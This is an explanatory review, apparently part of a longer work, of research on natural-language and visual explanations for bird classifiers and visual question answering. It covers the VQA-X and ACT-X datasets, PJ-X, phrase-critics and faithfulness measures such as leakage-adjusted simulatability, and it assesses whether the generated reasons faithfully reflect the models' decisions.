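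Because the model needs only descriptions, developers can apply it wherever people have captioned images of similar classes. XAITK's *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, the toolkit's entry for the model, presents this as an advantage and lists only one limitation, the need for such captions. But relying on descriptions also means that the model never learned from anyone's reasons. The causal claim comes from a fixed opening that names the predicted species, such as "This is a western grebe because", and the network writes only what follows.

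### What the scores and the bird watchers show

The researchers compared the full model with versions that lacked the photograph, the species or the reward. CIDEr, a standard score for captions, measures how many short word sequences a sentence shares with the human sentences for the same image, with more weight for rare sequences. Class similarity is the same measure computed against all the human sentences for the species. Class rank is the average position of the correct species when all 200 are ordered by that similarity. The last column shows how two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences for 91 images, from best (1) to worst (5).

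| Model | Receives photo | Receives species | Trained with reward | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | No | No | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | No | Yes | No | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Definition with reward | No | Yes | Yes | 51.7 | 48.8 | 15.5 | Not rated |
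| Explanation without reward | Yes | Yes | No | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation without species | Yes | No | Yes | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Full explanation model | Yes | Yes | Yes | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full model did best on every measure. Most of its gain in CIDEr over plain description came from the reward. Adding only the reward raised the score from 42.0 to 51.9, while adding only the species raised it to 44.7.

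The definition model with the reward writes the same sentence for every photograph of a species, yet its CIDEr score is well above that of the description model and only five points below that of the full model. CIDEr is meant to measure here how well a sentence fits its photograph, but a network that never receives the photograph can score well by listing features typical of the species. The full model does use the image to some extent. For two photographs of downy woodpeckers, its sentences included a red spot on the head only for the bird that had one, whereas the definition included it for both.

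The bird watchers' preference was slight, since an average rank of 2.78 is close to the 3 that random ranking would give every model. They ranked the explanation model without the species last, although it had the second-highest CIDEr score, so CIDEr is a poor substitute for their judgement.

In another test, five Mechanical Turk workers read each sentence and chose which of two photographs it referred to. At least four of the five chose correctly for 56 percent of 200 birds when the sentence came from the explanation model and 52 percent when it came from the description model, a difference of about eight birds. Both studies measured how well the sentences fit the bird or its species, not whether they helped people understand the classifier.

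### The charge of rationalisation

The sentence writer receives the 8,192 image features the classifier uses and the species it predicts, but not the classifier's 200 class scores or the final-layer weights that compute them from the features.

Suppose two classifiers differ only in their final layer. One gives large weights to features that respond to a red eye, and the other to features that respond to open water. Both classify a photograph as a western grebe. The model that generates the explanation receives the same features and the same species in both cases, so it is as likely to mention the red eye for the second classifier as for the first, even though the second relied on the water.

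Training does not correct this. The relevance loss compares the output with sentences by people who knew nothing about the image classifier, and the reward depends on whether a text classifier can identify the species from the output. Even if the image classifier relied on open water every time, neither would train the sentence generator to mention it unless people often did or it helped the text classifier.

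The *Generating Visual Explanations* preprint includes a small experiment that tests how much the sentences depend on the species name by changing the name while keeping the photograph. When the researchers labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured bird, the network generated a sentence with colours that were not in the photograph. When they gave a Baltimore oriole the same false label, the sentence mentioned red and yellow, which are close to the oriole's yellow-orange, so the photograph still had some influence.

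When the classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, the network gave the explanation "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". The researchers found that explanations for wrong predictions often mention features that the photograph shares with the predicted species. Because such an explanation fits the photograph, it could persuade a user to accept the wrong answer.

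Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns more generally that if one model makes the decisions and another learns to imitate human explanations, the explanations may be plausible without faithfully describing the decisions. The risk is greatest when developers optimise explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands. Lipton compares this with hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

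But Lipton accepts post hoc explanation, provided researchers state a clear objective and show that their explanations achieve it. He points out that people's own accounts of their decisions may come from a different process than the decisions do, and that an explanation can be informative without revealing how a model works. Post hoc explanation also lets developers keep an accurate but opaque model.

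The bird model partly meets that condition. Its stated aim is to justify predictions to people who don't know computer vision, and the red eye is useful to someone learning to recognise grebes, whatever the classifier relied on. However, the published version of *Generating Visual Explanations* also suggests that explanations could help people understand a network's mistakes and improve classifiers, and a justification can't be relied on for that. If the classifier confuses grebes with other birds because it relies on water, a developer who reads about red eyes will look for the fault in the wrong place. The paper also states that users are more likely to trust systems that can justify their predictions, which is a concern because this system justifies its wrong predictions too.

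Later papers criticise post hoc methods more broadly. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds few cases in which they are consistently faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that they can succeed in principle, but argues that standard training doesn't guarantee this, because it optimises only prediction and doesn't tie the terms of an explanation to the output. This applies to the bird model, whose classifier has no variable for "red eye" that the sentence could report. Being post hoc is only part of the problem, though, since a gradient heatmap is also post hoc and its values at least come from the class score being explained.

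### Checking each phrase against the photograph

The sentences could also mention features that were not in the image. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) note in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* that the 2016 training method only weakly ensures that the parts mentioned are present. If a feature is common in a species, the network can learn to mention it even when it isn't in the photograph. For one pigeon guillemot with a black beak, the 2016 model wrote "orange beak".

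*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), funded by the XAI program, added a phrase-critic, a network that scores how well a sentence matches the photograph. The 2016 model first generates 100 candidate sentences. Grammatical rules extract phrases such as "red beak" and "black face" from each. An existing model, trained on a large collection of labelled everyday images, then draws a box around the region that best fits each phrase and scores the match.

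These scores are hard to compare. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correctly located "yellow eye" because a belly's boundaries are less clear. The phrase-critic therefore computes a single relevance score S from all the phrases in a sentence, along with their regions and scores. The system discards candidate sentences to which the 2016 model assigns a low probability, such as one that lists "long neck" twice, and chooses the remaining sentence with the highest S.

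To train the phrase-critic, the researchers took human sentences and made false versions by changing a detail, for instance "red head" to "black head". The loss for each pair is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

If the true sentence scores 1.4 and the false one 0.9, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero only when the true sentence scores at least 1 point higher than the false one. Sentences about other birds made poor negative examples because they were often either obviously wrong or correct by chance.

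Mechanical Turk workers checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 test images. With the phrase-critic, 77.96 percent of phrases were correct, compared with 76.64 percent when the system chose the most probable sentence. The share of sentences with no wrong phrase rose more, from 52.10 to 61.97 percent in the paper's table, or from 51.49 to 59.67 percent in its text. Some of that gain could come from choosing sentences with fewer phrases, which have fewer chances for error. Using the box scores alone did slightly worse than choosing the most probable sentence.

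Nearly four in ten sentences still contained a mistake. In one, the phrase-critic accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit. The phrase-critic did better on FOIL, a dataset of everyday scenes in which some captions contain one wrong word. It classified 87.00 percent of captions correctly as right or wrong, compared with 64.14 percent for the best earlier model, and identified the wrong word 73.72 percent of the time.

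The phrase-critic reduces the number of sentences that misdescribe the image, but it can't detect when a sentence gives the wrong reason for the classifier's decision. It scores phrases against regions of the photograph and receives nothing from the classifier's final layer. If a grebe's eye is red, "red eye" gets a high score even when the classifier relied on the water. Hendricks and colleagues don't claim that their sentences report the classifier's actual reasons, and call them "rationalizations".

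The boxes may make the remaining fault harder to notice. Workers found explanations with boxes more informative 41.9 percent of the time and equally informative 49.3 percent of the time. But a box around the eye shows where the phrase applies, and a user could easily mistake it for a heatmap of what the classifier used. The journal version, *Generating visual explanations with natural language* (Hendricks, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2021), combines the sentence writer and the phrase-critic in one system and keeps the 2016 criteria that sentences must distinguish the class and match the image. Neither criterion requires a sentence to be faithful to the classifier. Other researchers tried to test or enforce faithfulness separately.

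### Sentences about missing evidence

A user may also want to know why the answer was not another species. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, reused the same components to write sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." The system works as follows:

1. Find the most similar photograph of a different species.
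2. Collect the phrases that the 2016 model writes for that other species.
3. Score each phrase against the original photograph with the phrase-critic, and take the one with the lowest score.
4. Turn the phrase into a negative sentence by rule.

These sentences can mention a distinguishing feature that an ordinary explanation leaves out. The 2016 model justified "blue-winged warbler" with a yellow body, a black wing and a pointed black beak, all of which also fit the common yellowthroat. The new sentence added that the bird did not have a black face, which distinguishes it from the yellowthroat.

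No dataset contained human sentences about missing features, so the researchers checked whether the supposedly missing phrase appeared in the human descriptions of the photograph. It appeared in 7.37 percent of cases when the phrase-critic chose the phrase and 16.26 percent when the phrase was chosen at random. The true error rates are probably higher, because people don't describe everything they see.

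The researchers call these explanations counterfactual, but they never changed a photograph to see whether the classifier's output changed. They considered edits such as recolouring a bird's wing but judged them too difficult. "If this bird were a scarlet tanager, it would have black wings" is a statement about birds, and it doesn't imply that the classifier would label the bird a scarlet tanager if its wings were black, since the classifier's output might not depend on the wings at all. Hendricks and colleagues state that their text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning.

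## Answering a question, pointing and giving a reason: the VQA-X experiment

The bird model learned from descriptions because nobody had yet collected people's written explanations of why an image gets a particular label. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced two such collections, VQA-X for answers to questions about photographs and ACT-X for activities shown in photographs. They also built the Pointing and Justification model (PJ-X), which answers a question, marks part of the photograph and writes a reason.

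The preprint, *Attentive Explanations*, first appeared in December 2016, five months before the XAI program began. It lists DARPA among its funders but does not name a program. The Berkeley team later used both datasets in the first phase of the XAI program.

### Collecting reasons and evidence

The questions in VQA-X come from a large public VQA dataset of everyday scenes. Many questions in that dataset, such as "What is the color of the banana?", are easy to answer but hard to give a reason for. Park and colleagues therefore used earlier annotations that estimate how old a person must be to answer each question, and looked for questions with an estimated age of at least nine.

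VQA-X also includes complementary pairs, in which the same question has different answers for two similar photographs. For example, the answer to "Is the water calm?" is "no" for a photograph with waves and "yes" for one without. A model that has memorised one reason for each type of question will fail on at least one photograph in each pair.

Annotators received the photograph, the question and the correct answer, and wrote a clause to follow "because". For ACT-X, they completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because", using at least ten words and without naming the activity. The annotators therefore justified correct answers, and no model's answers were involved.

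| | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 28,180 | 18,030 |
| Items to explain | 32,886 question-answer pairs | 397 activities |
| Written reasons | 41,817 | 54,090 |
| Average words per reason | 8.64 | 13.95 |
| Complementary pairs | 6,800 | None |
| Drawings of the evidence | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Each ACT-X photograph has three reasons. In VQA-X, most training questions have only one, while validation and test questions have three.

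For the drawings, Mechanical Turk workers outlined the objects or regions that best justified the answer. They could see the whole photograph, whereas the VQA-HAT annotators had to sharpen parts of a blurred one and might uncover irrelevant regions while searching. Park and colleagues used the drawings only to test the model.

### From the answer to a second attention map

PJ-X starts with a convolutional network that divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and produces a vector fᵢ for each cell i. An LSTM encodes the question as a vector q. The rest of the computation has five steps, with W and b standing for learned weights and constants:

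1. Combine each cell with the question by multiplying the vectors element by element: uᵢ = (W₁fᵢ + b₁) ⊙ q. After normalisation, two small layers and a softmax turn these vectors into attention weights αᵢ, the answering map.
2. Form the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢfᵢ, multiply it by q, and compute a score for each of 3,000 possible answers. The highest score determines the answer ŷ.
3. Turn the answer into a vector: e = W₃ tanh(W₂ŷ + b₂) + b₃.
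4. Combine the answer with each cell: tᵢ = (W₄uᵢ + b₄) ⊙ e. Normalisation, two more layers and another softmax give a new set of weights βᵢ, the explanation map.
5. Combine the newly weighted image with the question and the answer: x = (W₅ Σᵢ βᵢfᵢ + b₅) ⊙ (W₆q + b₆) ⊙ e. An LSTM receives x and writes the reason one word at a time.

For ACT-X, which has no questions, Park and colleagues replaced q with a vector of ones and the list of answers with the 397 activities.

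In the paper's main example, the question is "Is this a healthy meal?" For one photograph, PJ-X answers "no", gives a reason that mentions a hot dog and toppings, and marks the hot dog in the image. For another, it answers "yes" because the meal "contains a variety of vegetables on the table". The explanation map marks the vegetables but not the bread.

A small example shows how the answer changes the explanation map. Suppose a photograph contains a hot dog and a salad, with uᵢ equal to (2, 1) for the hot dog and (1, 2) for the salad. The answer vector e is (1, 0) for "no" and (0, 1) for "yes". If we leave out the learned weights and the normalisation, a cell's relevance is the dot product of uᵢ and e. For "no", the hot dog scores 2 and the salad 1, and for "yes" the scores are reversed.

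| Answer supplied | Relevance of hot dog, salad | Weights in the explanation map |
|---|---|---|
| No | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Yes | 1, 2 | 0.27, 0.73 |

Both rows use the same photograph and question, so the explanation map moves from the hot dog to the salad only because the answer changed. The map therefore shows where the model finds support for an answer it already has. PJ-X can also explain an answer it did not produce. In their main test of the explanation sentences, Park and colleagues supplied the correct answer at step 3 instead of the predicted one.

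The answering map, by contrast, takes part in producing the answer. According to *Attentive Explanations*, the model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies the decision. The rank correlation between its two maps on VQA-X was 0.4563. The preprint calls this high alignment, but the maps can still differ greatly on individual photographs. In one example, the explanation map covers more of a sheep than the answering map does, because the sentence mentions its four legs and long hair.

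The preprint shows both maps, so a reader can compare them. The published paper shows the explanation map as the model's visual explanation and uses the answering map only as a baseline. It describes both the pointing and the text as post hoc justifications of the answer.

Training encourages the explanation map to match human reasons rather than the answering process. VQA-X is much smaller than the full VQA dataset, so Park and colleagues first trained the answering network on the full dataset. They then trained the explanation part on the human reasons, with the answering network's weights either frozen or adjusted further. The explanation map learns to select regions that make the words of the human reason easier to predict, without any correct regions to copy. If the answering network is frozen, this training can't change what that network relies on.

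### Scores for the written reasons

Park and colleagues compared the generated reasons with human ones using CIDEr and four other automatic measures. They also selected 1,000 test cases from each dataset that the model had answered correctly. Three people compared each generated reason with a human one, without knowing which was which. The table gives the percentage of generated reasons that two or more of the three judged at least as good as the human one. All the models in the table received the correct answer.

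| Model | CIDEr, VQA-X | As good or better, VQA-X | CIDEr, ACT-X | As good or better, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 bird model, retrained on descriptions | Not tested | Not tested | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| PJ-X, trained on descriptions | 36.2 | 34.5 | 20.3 | 22.9 |
| PJ-X without the explanation map | 66.3 | 40.1 | 33.3 | 21.4 |
| Full PJ-X | 73.4 | 45.1 | 58.7 | 38.2 |

The full model did best, but fewer than half of its reasons matched the human standard, even though the test included only correct answers.

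Training on reasons instead of descriptions doubled the CIDEr score on VQA-X, but the judges' preference rose by only about ten percentage points. Part of the gain in CIDEr probably comes from style, because a model trained on reasons learns the phrasing of the sentences it is scored against. On ACT-X, the version without the explanation map had a much higher CIDEr score than the version trained on descriptions, but the judges rated it slightly lower.

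The explanation map clearly improved the sentences for ACT-X, but the evidence for VQA-X is less consistent. In the preprint, which used a smaller version of the dataset and 250 images for the human judgements, the model scored 33.6 percent with the map and 34.4 percent without it. A captioning model that received neither the question nor the answer scored only 19.2 percent on VQA-X in the same preprint, as expected, since a photograph can go with many different questions.

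When the full model received its own predicted answers instead of the correct ones, its CIDEr score fell from 73.4 to 71.3 on VQA-X and from 58.7 to 22.0 on ACT-X. Park and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the explanations are consistent with the answers. If the model mistakes one activity for another, it writes a reason for the wrong activity, and that reason differs from the human reasons for the right one.

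Some of the generated reasons may also depend little on the photograph. In the preprint, 29.70 percent of the reasons generated for VQA-X validation questions were exact copies of training sentences, compared with 0.66 percent for ACT-X. The preprint suggests this is because VQA-X had only one reason for each training question. ACT-X reasons are also longer, which makes exact copies less likely. A copied reason can still be correct, since the same sentence can fit many photographs of surfers.

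### Scores for pointing

To test the maps, Park and colleagues compared them with the regions people had drawn. They used rank correlation and Earth Mover's Distance, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution of weight into another, so a lower distance means a closer match. If a map puts all its weight on one cell and the annotator marked only a cell three steps away, the distance is 3. If half of that weight were on the marked cell instead, the distance would be 1.5.

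| Map | Distance, VQA-X | Distance, ACT-X | Correlation, VQA-X | Correlation, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random point | 6.71 | 6.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal weight everywhere | 3.60 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answering map | 2.77 | 4.78 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Explanation map | 2.64 | 2.54 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The explanation map agreed best with the drawings. Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write reasons improves pointing, which is true if good pointing means marking the same things people would.

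The ACT-X results show why that definition matters. On the distance measure, the answering map did worse than a map with equal weight everywhere, and its correlation with the drawings was close to zero. Yet the network used this map to recognise the activity. The explanation map would look more plausible to users, but showing it instead would hide that the network attends to regions people wouldn't choose. The shorter version of *Attentive Explanations* notes that answering maps can help with debugging but are not necessarily the best way to show evidence that agrees with human justifications.

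### What similarity to human reasons can establish

A high score shows that the model can give a relevant reason in ordinary language, which helps someone who wants to know what in the photograph supports an answer. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have given a good reason that differs from the one to three reasons that people wrote.

Neither score measures faithfulness. If the answering network returned "no" to "Is this a healthy meal?" whenever it detected a paper tray, a sentence citing the hot dog and a map highlighting it would still score well, while a sentence that correctly cited the tray would score badly.

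Complementary pairs are a stricter test of whether the model has memorised its reasons, but the answer changes with the photograph, so the sentence about calm water could change simply because the sentence generator received "yes" instead of "no". The preprint has more informative examples in which the question and answer stay the same. The model answered "airport" when asked where each of two photographs was taken, but mentioned planes and trucks for one and a baggage carousel for the other. The photograph must have influenced the sentence in these examples, though it may not have influenced the answer in the same way.

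Reasons for wrong answers are especially easy to misread. Asked "Should we stop?" about a photograph with a red light, the model answered "no" and added "because the light is green". The preprint suggests that the model mistook the red light for a green one. But the network that writes the explanation had already received the answer "no", and a green light is the usual reason for not stopping. It might have written the same sentence even if the answering network had made its mistake for an unrelated reason. In another example, the model wrongly answered that a swimming bear was eating and gave the reason that it "is hungry and likes food", which names nothing visible.

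Park and colleagues also had people use the explanations to judge whether the model had answered correctly. This tests how useful the explanations are more directly than measuring similarity does.

### Use and criticism of the datasets

XAITK's *Datasets with multimodal explanations* recommends VQA-X and ACT-X as a benchmark for the "correctness" of generated explanations. The datasets can serve this purpose if a correct explanation is one that fits the photograph and the answer, though later researchers found problems even with using them in this narrower sense.

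VQA-X became part of e-ViL, a benchmark that combines it with two other datasets. The benchmark scores the accuracy of the answers and has people rate the explanations (*Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations*, 2022). *NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) reprints e-ViL's results for several models, including one that used only the question and the answer. On VQA-X, this model scored 49.9 on CIDEr, compared with 82.7 for PJ-X. But on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of sentences, it scored 85.3 and PJ-X 84.6. The best model in e-ViL's original comparison scored only 87.0.

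A model can therefore give reasons close to the human ones without using the photograph, partly because a generic reason fits many VQA-X questions. If the question is "What room is this?" and the answer is "bedroom", then "because there is a bed in the room" will nearly always be acceptable.

Sammani and colleagues proposed two further tests. In one, a text model is given the question and the reason, without the photograph, and has to work out the answer. With human reasons, it succeeded in 86.35 percent of VQA-X cases and 65.09 percent of ACT-X cases. With reasons from their own model, which writes the answer and the reason as one text, it succeeded in 77.82 and 48.14 percent. The ACT-X result is clearer evidence that human reasons are informative, because ACT-X has no question that might give the answer away. However, any reason that implies the answer can score well on this test, even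 a false one such as "the light is green".

In their other test, they ask the same question about several similar photographs and measure how similar the reasons are. High similarity suggests that the model has memorised its reasons, but some similarity is appropriate when the photographs contain the same evidence.

The quality of the human reasons also varies. In *CLEVR-X*, Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2022) found that some VQA-X reasons merely describe the image, while others depend on background knowledge, such as one that dates a scene to the early 1950s by the design of the cars. They note that VQA-X contains few counting questions. Their alternative, CLEVR-X, uses computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Software follows the steps needed to answer each question, records the relevant objects and writes them into a sentence, so the reference reasons are correct and complete. CLEVR-X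 avoids human error but lacks the everyday scenes and common sense that made VQA-X interesting.

*Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations* (2023) gives examples of obvious errors in VQA-X and a similar dataset, A-OKVQA. They include wrong answers, questions that can be answered without the image, and typos such as "house" for "horse", which can badly affect what a model learns to write.

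Researchers still use VQA-X despite these problems. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) used it to study how explanations affect people's understanding of VQA systems, and *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) includes it in an overview of VQA datasets. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether explanations stay consistent after small changes to the question or the image. In its opening example, a model correctly explains that a skier is "wearing goggles" to protect her eyes. When the question says "using goggles" instead, the model answers that she is taking a photograph because she "is using a camera", a reason that fits the new answer but not the image.

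Yeh and colleagues also removed objects from images and found that this could make the explanations inconsistent. The rewording test is easier to interpret because rewording leaves the right answer and reason unchanged, while removing an object that a reason mentions should sometimes change the reason.

*ExCritique* (2026) presents an interactive system that displays the image, question, answer, explanation and automatic scores for each case together, so that users can look for unsupported claims, missing evidence and misleading scores. A user could notice the imaginary camera this way.

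## Attempts to tie the written reason to the answer

The bird model and PJ-X learned to write explanations by imitating people's sentences, and their training did not take into account what the answering network had relied on. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, a partner in the Raytheon BBN team, used XAI funding to build two systems that tie the reason more closely to the answer. In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) trained a network only on human reasons that seemed to match the evidence behind the answer. The later system compares reasons for rival answers before choosing an answer. Other groups, working mostly with text, developed tests of whether a model's written reason is connected to its answer.

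### Selecting reasons that match the answer

The answering network is a version of Up-Down (UpDn), a VQA model that gives attention weights to objects instead of grid cells. Wu and Mooney divided each photograph into at most 80 segments that follow the outlines of objects. They trained the network to answer questions and then froze its weights. A second network, made of two stacked LSTMs, generates the written reason. It receives the segment features, weighted by the answering network's attention and combined with vectors for the question and the answer.

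During training, the method applies Grad-CAM twice for each human reason in VQA-X. One application gives each segment's importance for the score of the predicted answer. The other gives each segment's importance for the probability that the writer assigns to the human reason. The faithfulness score is the cosine between the two lists of values:

S = cos(g_answer, g_reason)

Suppose the question is "What sport is pictured?" and the photograph has two segments, a surfer and a wave, with importance values of 4 and 1 for the answer "surfing". A reason about the man on the board, with values of 3 and 2, scores 0.94. A reason about the water, with values of 0 and 3, scores 0.24. The threshold is 0.3, so the writer learns only from the first reason. Training also reduces 1 − S for the reasons that pass, which pushes the writer to depend on the same segments as the answer.

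VQA-X contains reasons only for correct answers, so Wu and Mooney also dropped the reasons for questions that the network had answered wrongly. This left about 15,000 of 29,459 reasons. In the last round of training, about 30 percent of the human reasons could not be traced to image segments that mattered for the answer. Wu and Mooney say this could be because the reason doesn't match the network's evidence, or because the explanation generator hasn't learned which words go with which segments. The filter can't distinguish between these causes because it uses the generator's own gradients.

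The system also links words to segments. For each word, a small component estimates how much the word should depend on the image and how much on the preceding text. If a common noun gets an image weight above 0.5, the system links it to the segment with the highest attention at that moment, as long as that attention exceeds 0.2. The user sees the noun and its segment in the same colour. In 1,000 explanations of correct answers, the system linked an average of 1.6 words per sentence. About 70 percent of Mechanical Turk ratings were positive, both for how well the segments supported the answer and for how well they fitted the words.

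To measure faithfulness, Wu and Mooney used LIME to find influential segments by blanking out random segments 256 times, then compared these with the linked segments. They computed the cosine similarity between each influential segment's features and those of the most similar linked segment, and averaged the similarities using LIME's weights. The table shows this score for LIME explanations limited to two segments, along with the Grad-CAM score S.

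| Training reasons (about 15,000 each) | CIDEr | Agreement with LIME | Grad-CAM score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 83.4 | 0.601 | 0.38 |
| Filtered | 85.1 | 0.651 | 0.45 |
| Filtered, with 1 − S in the loss | 86.7 | 0.705 | 0.56 |

The rise in S is weak evidence because the training optimised S. The LIME result is more independent, but the cosine can also be high when the linked segment merely looks like the influential one, such as another person on the beach. Without a score for randomly chosen segments, 0.705 is also hard to judge.

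All three versions had higher CIDEr scores than PJ-X's 71.3. Wu and Mooney suggest that faithful reasons may match human ones better than reasons from a model trained simply to copy people. That holds when the number of training reasons is equal. But the same system scored 88.8 when trained on all the reasons, without the filter, so most of the improvement over PJ-X came from other parts of the design.

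The method makes the answer and the reason depend on similar segments. This is a limited kind of faithfulness, because the method doesn't check what is written about a segment. The answer "surfing" could depend on the man's wetsuit while the written reason is that he is riding a wave, and both would give the surfer a high importance value. The score also leaves out the wording of the question, as do the Grad-CAM maps it compares.

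The filter can only choose among reasons that people wrote. If the model answers "loading" because of yellow lines on the ground, and no annotator mentioned the lines, the filter can reject every human reason for that photograph. This keeps the explanation generator from learning a false reason, but doesn't teach it to mention the lines when it has to explain an answer about a similar photograph later.

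### Using reasons to choose between answers

The second system uses reasons before the answer is final. Wu, Chen and Mooney (2020), in *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations*, describe a procedure that works on top of an existing VQA model:

1. The VQA model proposes its ten most probable answers.
2. For each answer, the system searches VQA-X for training questions with the same answer and retrieves the human reasons for the eight whose question and image are most similar.
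3. A verification network scores how well each reason supports its answer, given the question and the image. The score lies between 0 and 1.
4. The system multiplies each answer's original probability by the highest score among its reasons, and chooses the answer with the largest product.

P_final(a) = P(a) × max S(question, image, a, reason)

In one example, the question about a photograph of a train is "Is this in an Asian country?" The VQA model gives "no" a confidence of 0.88 and "yes" 0.79. The reasons retrieved for "no" include a claim that the wording on the train is in English, and their best verification score is 0.17. The reasons for "yes" include one that mentions signs in Japanese, and their best score is 0.97. Multiplying each answer's confidence by its best verification score gives 0.15 for "no" and 0.77 for "yes", so the answer changes to "yes", which is correct.

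The verification network learned from human reasons paired with their own question, image and answer. For negative examples, the researchers replaced the image, the question, the answer, the reason, or both the answer and the reason. The replacement reasons were the most convincing ones available for a wrong answer, so the network couldn't succeed just by recognising a well-written sentence.

In a variant, the system writes new reasons with a version of the 2018 writer that also takes the retrieved reasons as input. The table gives percent accuracy on 3,427 VQA-X questions. LXMERT is the VQA transformer that Chefer and colleagues used in their tests.

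| VQA model | Initial training data | Without reasons | With written reasons | With retrieved reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | VQA-X only | 74.2 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| LXMERT | VQA-X only | 76.8 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| UpDn | Full VQA dataset | 83.6 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| LXMERT | Full VQA dataset | 83.7 | 84.1 | 84.7 |

Retrieved reasons raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for UpDn and 1.2 for LXMERT when the models had trained only on VQA-X. With the full VQA dataset, the gains were 1.8 and 1.0 points.

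Most of the 4.5-point gain came from using the human reasons as extra training material, rather than from comparing reasons at test time. UpDn reached 77.8 percent when Wu and colleagues kept the new training but left out the multiplication in step 4, and 75.3 percent when they used the multiplication but left the VQA model's weights unchanged. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan had found that random image regions improved a VQA model as much as the regions people marked. A similar control with shuffled reasons would show how much the content of the reasons matters here.

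Multiplying the VQA model's original probability by the verification score lets the reason affect the answer. In the train example, replacing the reasons for "yes" with poor ones would have changed the answer. However, the reason explains only the verification score, and nothing explains why the VQA model gave "no" a probability of 0.88.

Generated reasons helped less than retrieved ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the generator, which was trained only on reasons for correct answers, tends to support the correct answer whichever answer it is given to explain. It also sometimes mentions things that aren't in the image. They warn that a user could still accept a wrong answer because the system gave a reasonable explanation for it.

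In the team's retrospective, Ferguson and colleagues write that judges rated the new system's reasons as good as or better than human ones 55.6 percent of the time, against 49.5 percent for the 2018 system. The 2020 paper describes a different measure. Judges compared 500 pairs of human and generated reasons for each system, giving a reason two points for a win and one for a tie. The researchers divided the generated reasons' points by the human reasons' points. A ratio of 0.556 means the generated reasons won about 36 percent of all the points, a small improvement on the older system's 33 percent. Depending on the number of ties, anywhere from 36 to 71 percent of the new reasons could have been judged at least as good as the human ones.

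### Whether a reason helps an observer predict the output

Scoring reasons by their similarity to human ones can even reward unfaithful reasons. If a model gives a wrong answer and then a reason for the right one, that reason will match the human text better than a reason for the wrong answer would. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead measured whether a reason helps an observer predict the model's output, right or wrong, but only for text tasks.

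A reason can help in an uninformative way by giving the answer away. "Because they are loading the trucks" lets anyone predict "loading". Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and they don't regard it as a fault in itself, since human reasons leaked the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in the other. They control for it as follows:

1. An observer predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the reason alone, and from both together.
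2. A reason counts as leaking if the observer predicts the output correctly from the reason alone.
3. Within the leaking and the non-leaking group separately, the researchers calculate how much adding the reason to the input improves the observer's accuracy.
4. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score (LAS) is the plain average of the two improvements:

LAS = (LAS_leaking + LAS_non-leaking) / 2

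Suppose 80 of 100 reasons leak. In that group the observer's accuracy rises from 70 to 95 percent, and among the other 20 it falls from 60 to 45 percent. The overall improvement is 17 points, but LAS is (25 − 15) / 2 = 5, because it weights the two groups equally.

The observer was T5, a pretrained text transformer, and the models under test were also based on T5. One task, CommonsenseQA, consists of multiple-choice questions. In the other, SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last column shows the observer's uncorrected accuracy in percent.

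| Source of the reasons | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Observer's accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | 14.73 | 90.11 |
| Shared model, reason written from the input alone | −15.83 | −7.07 | 81.05 |
| Shared model, reason written from the input and the answer | 4.34 | −1.31 | 92.31 |
| Reason written first, then used to choose the answer | 0.55 | 3.76 | 82.21 |
| A reason for every possible answer, then a choice | 6.74 | 10.32 | 88.53 |

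On CommonsenseQA, the reasons in the third row let the observer predict the output more often than human reasons did, yet their LAS is slightly below zero, which shows why the correction matters. The model that wrote a reason for every possible answer did best among the models. Its structure resembles that of Wu and colleagues' system, for which nobody computed LAS. The estimates for SNLI are imprecise, with a margin of about 4.5 points on the best model's score.

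BLEU, another measure of overlap with human sentences, did not correlate with LAS. Mechanical Turk ratings did not correlate well with LAS either, and the strongest predictor of those ratings was whether the reason leaked the answer. This casts some doubt on the human ratings of VQA-X reasons, because judges may like a reason that only restates the answer.

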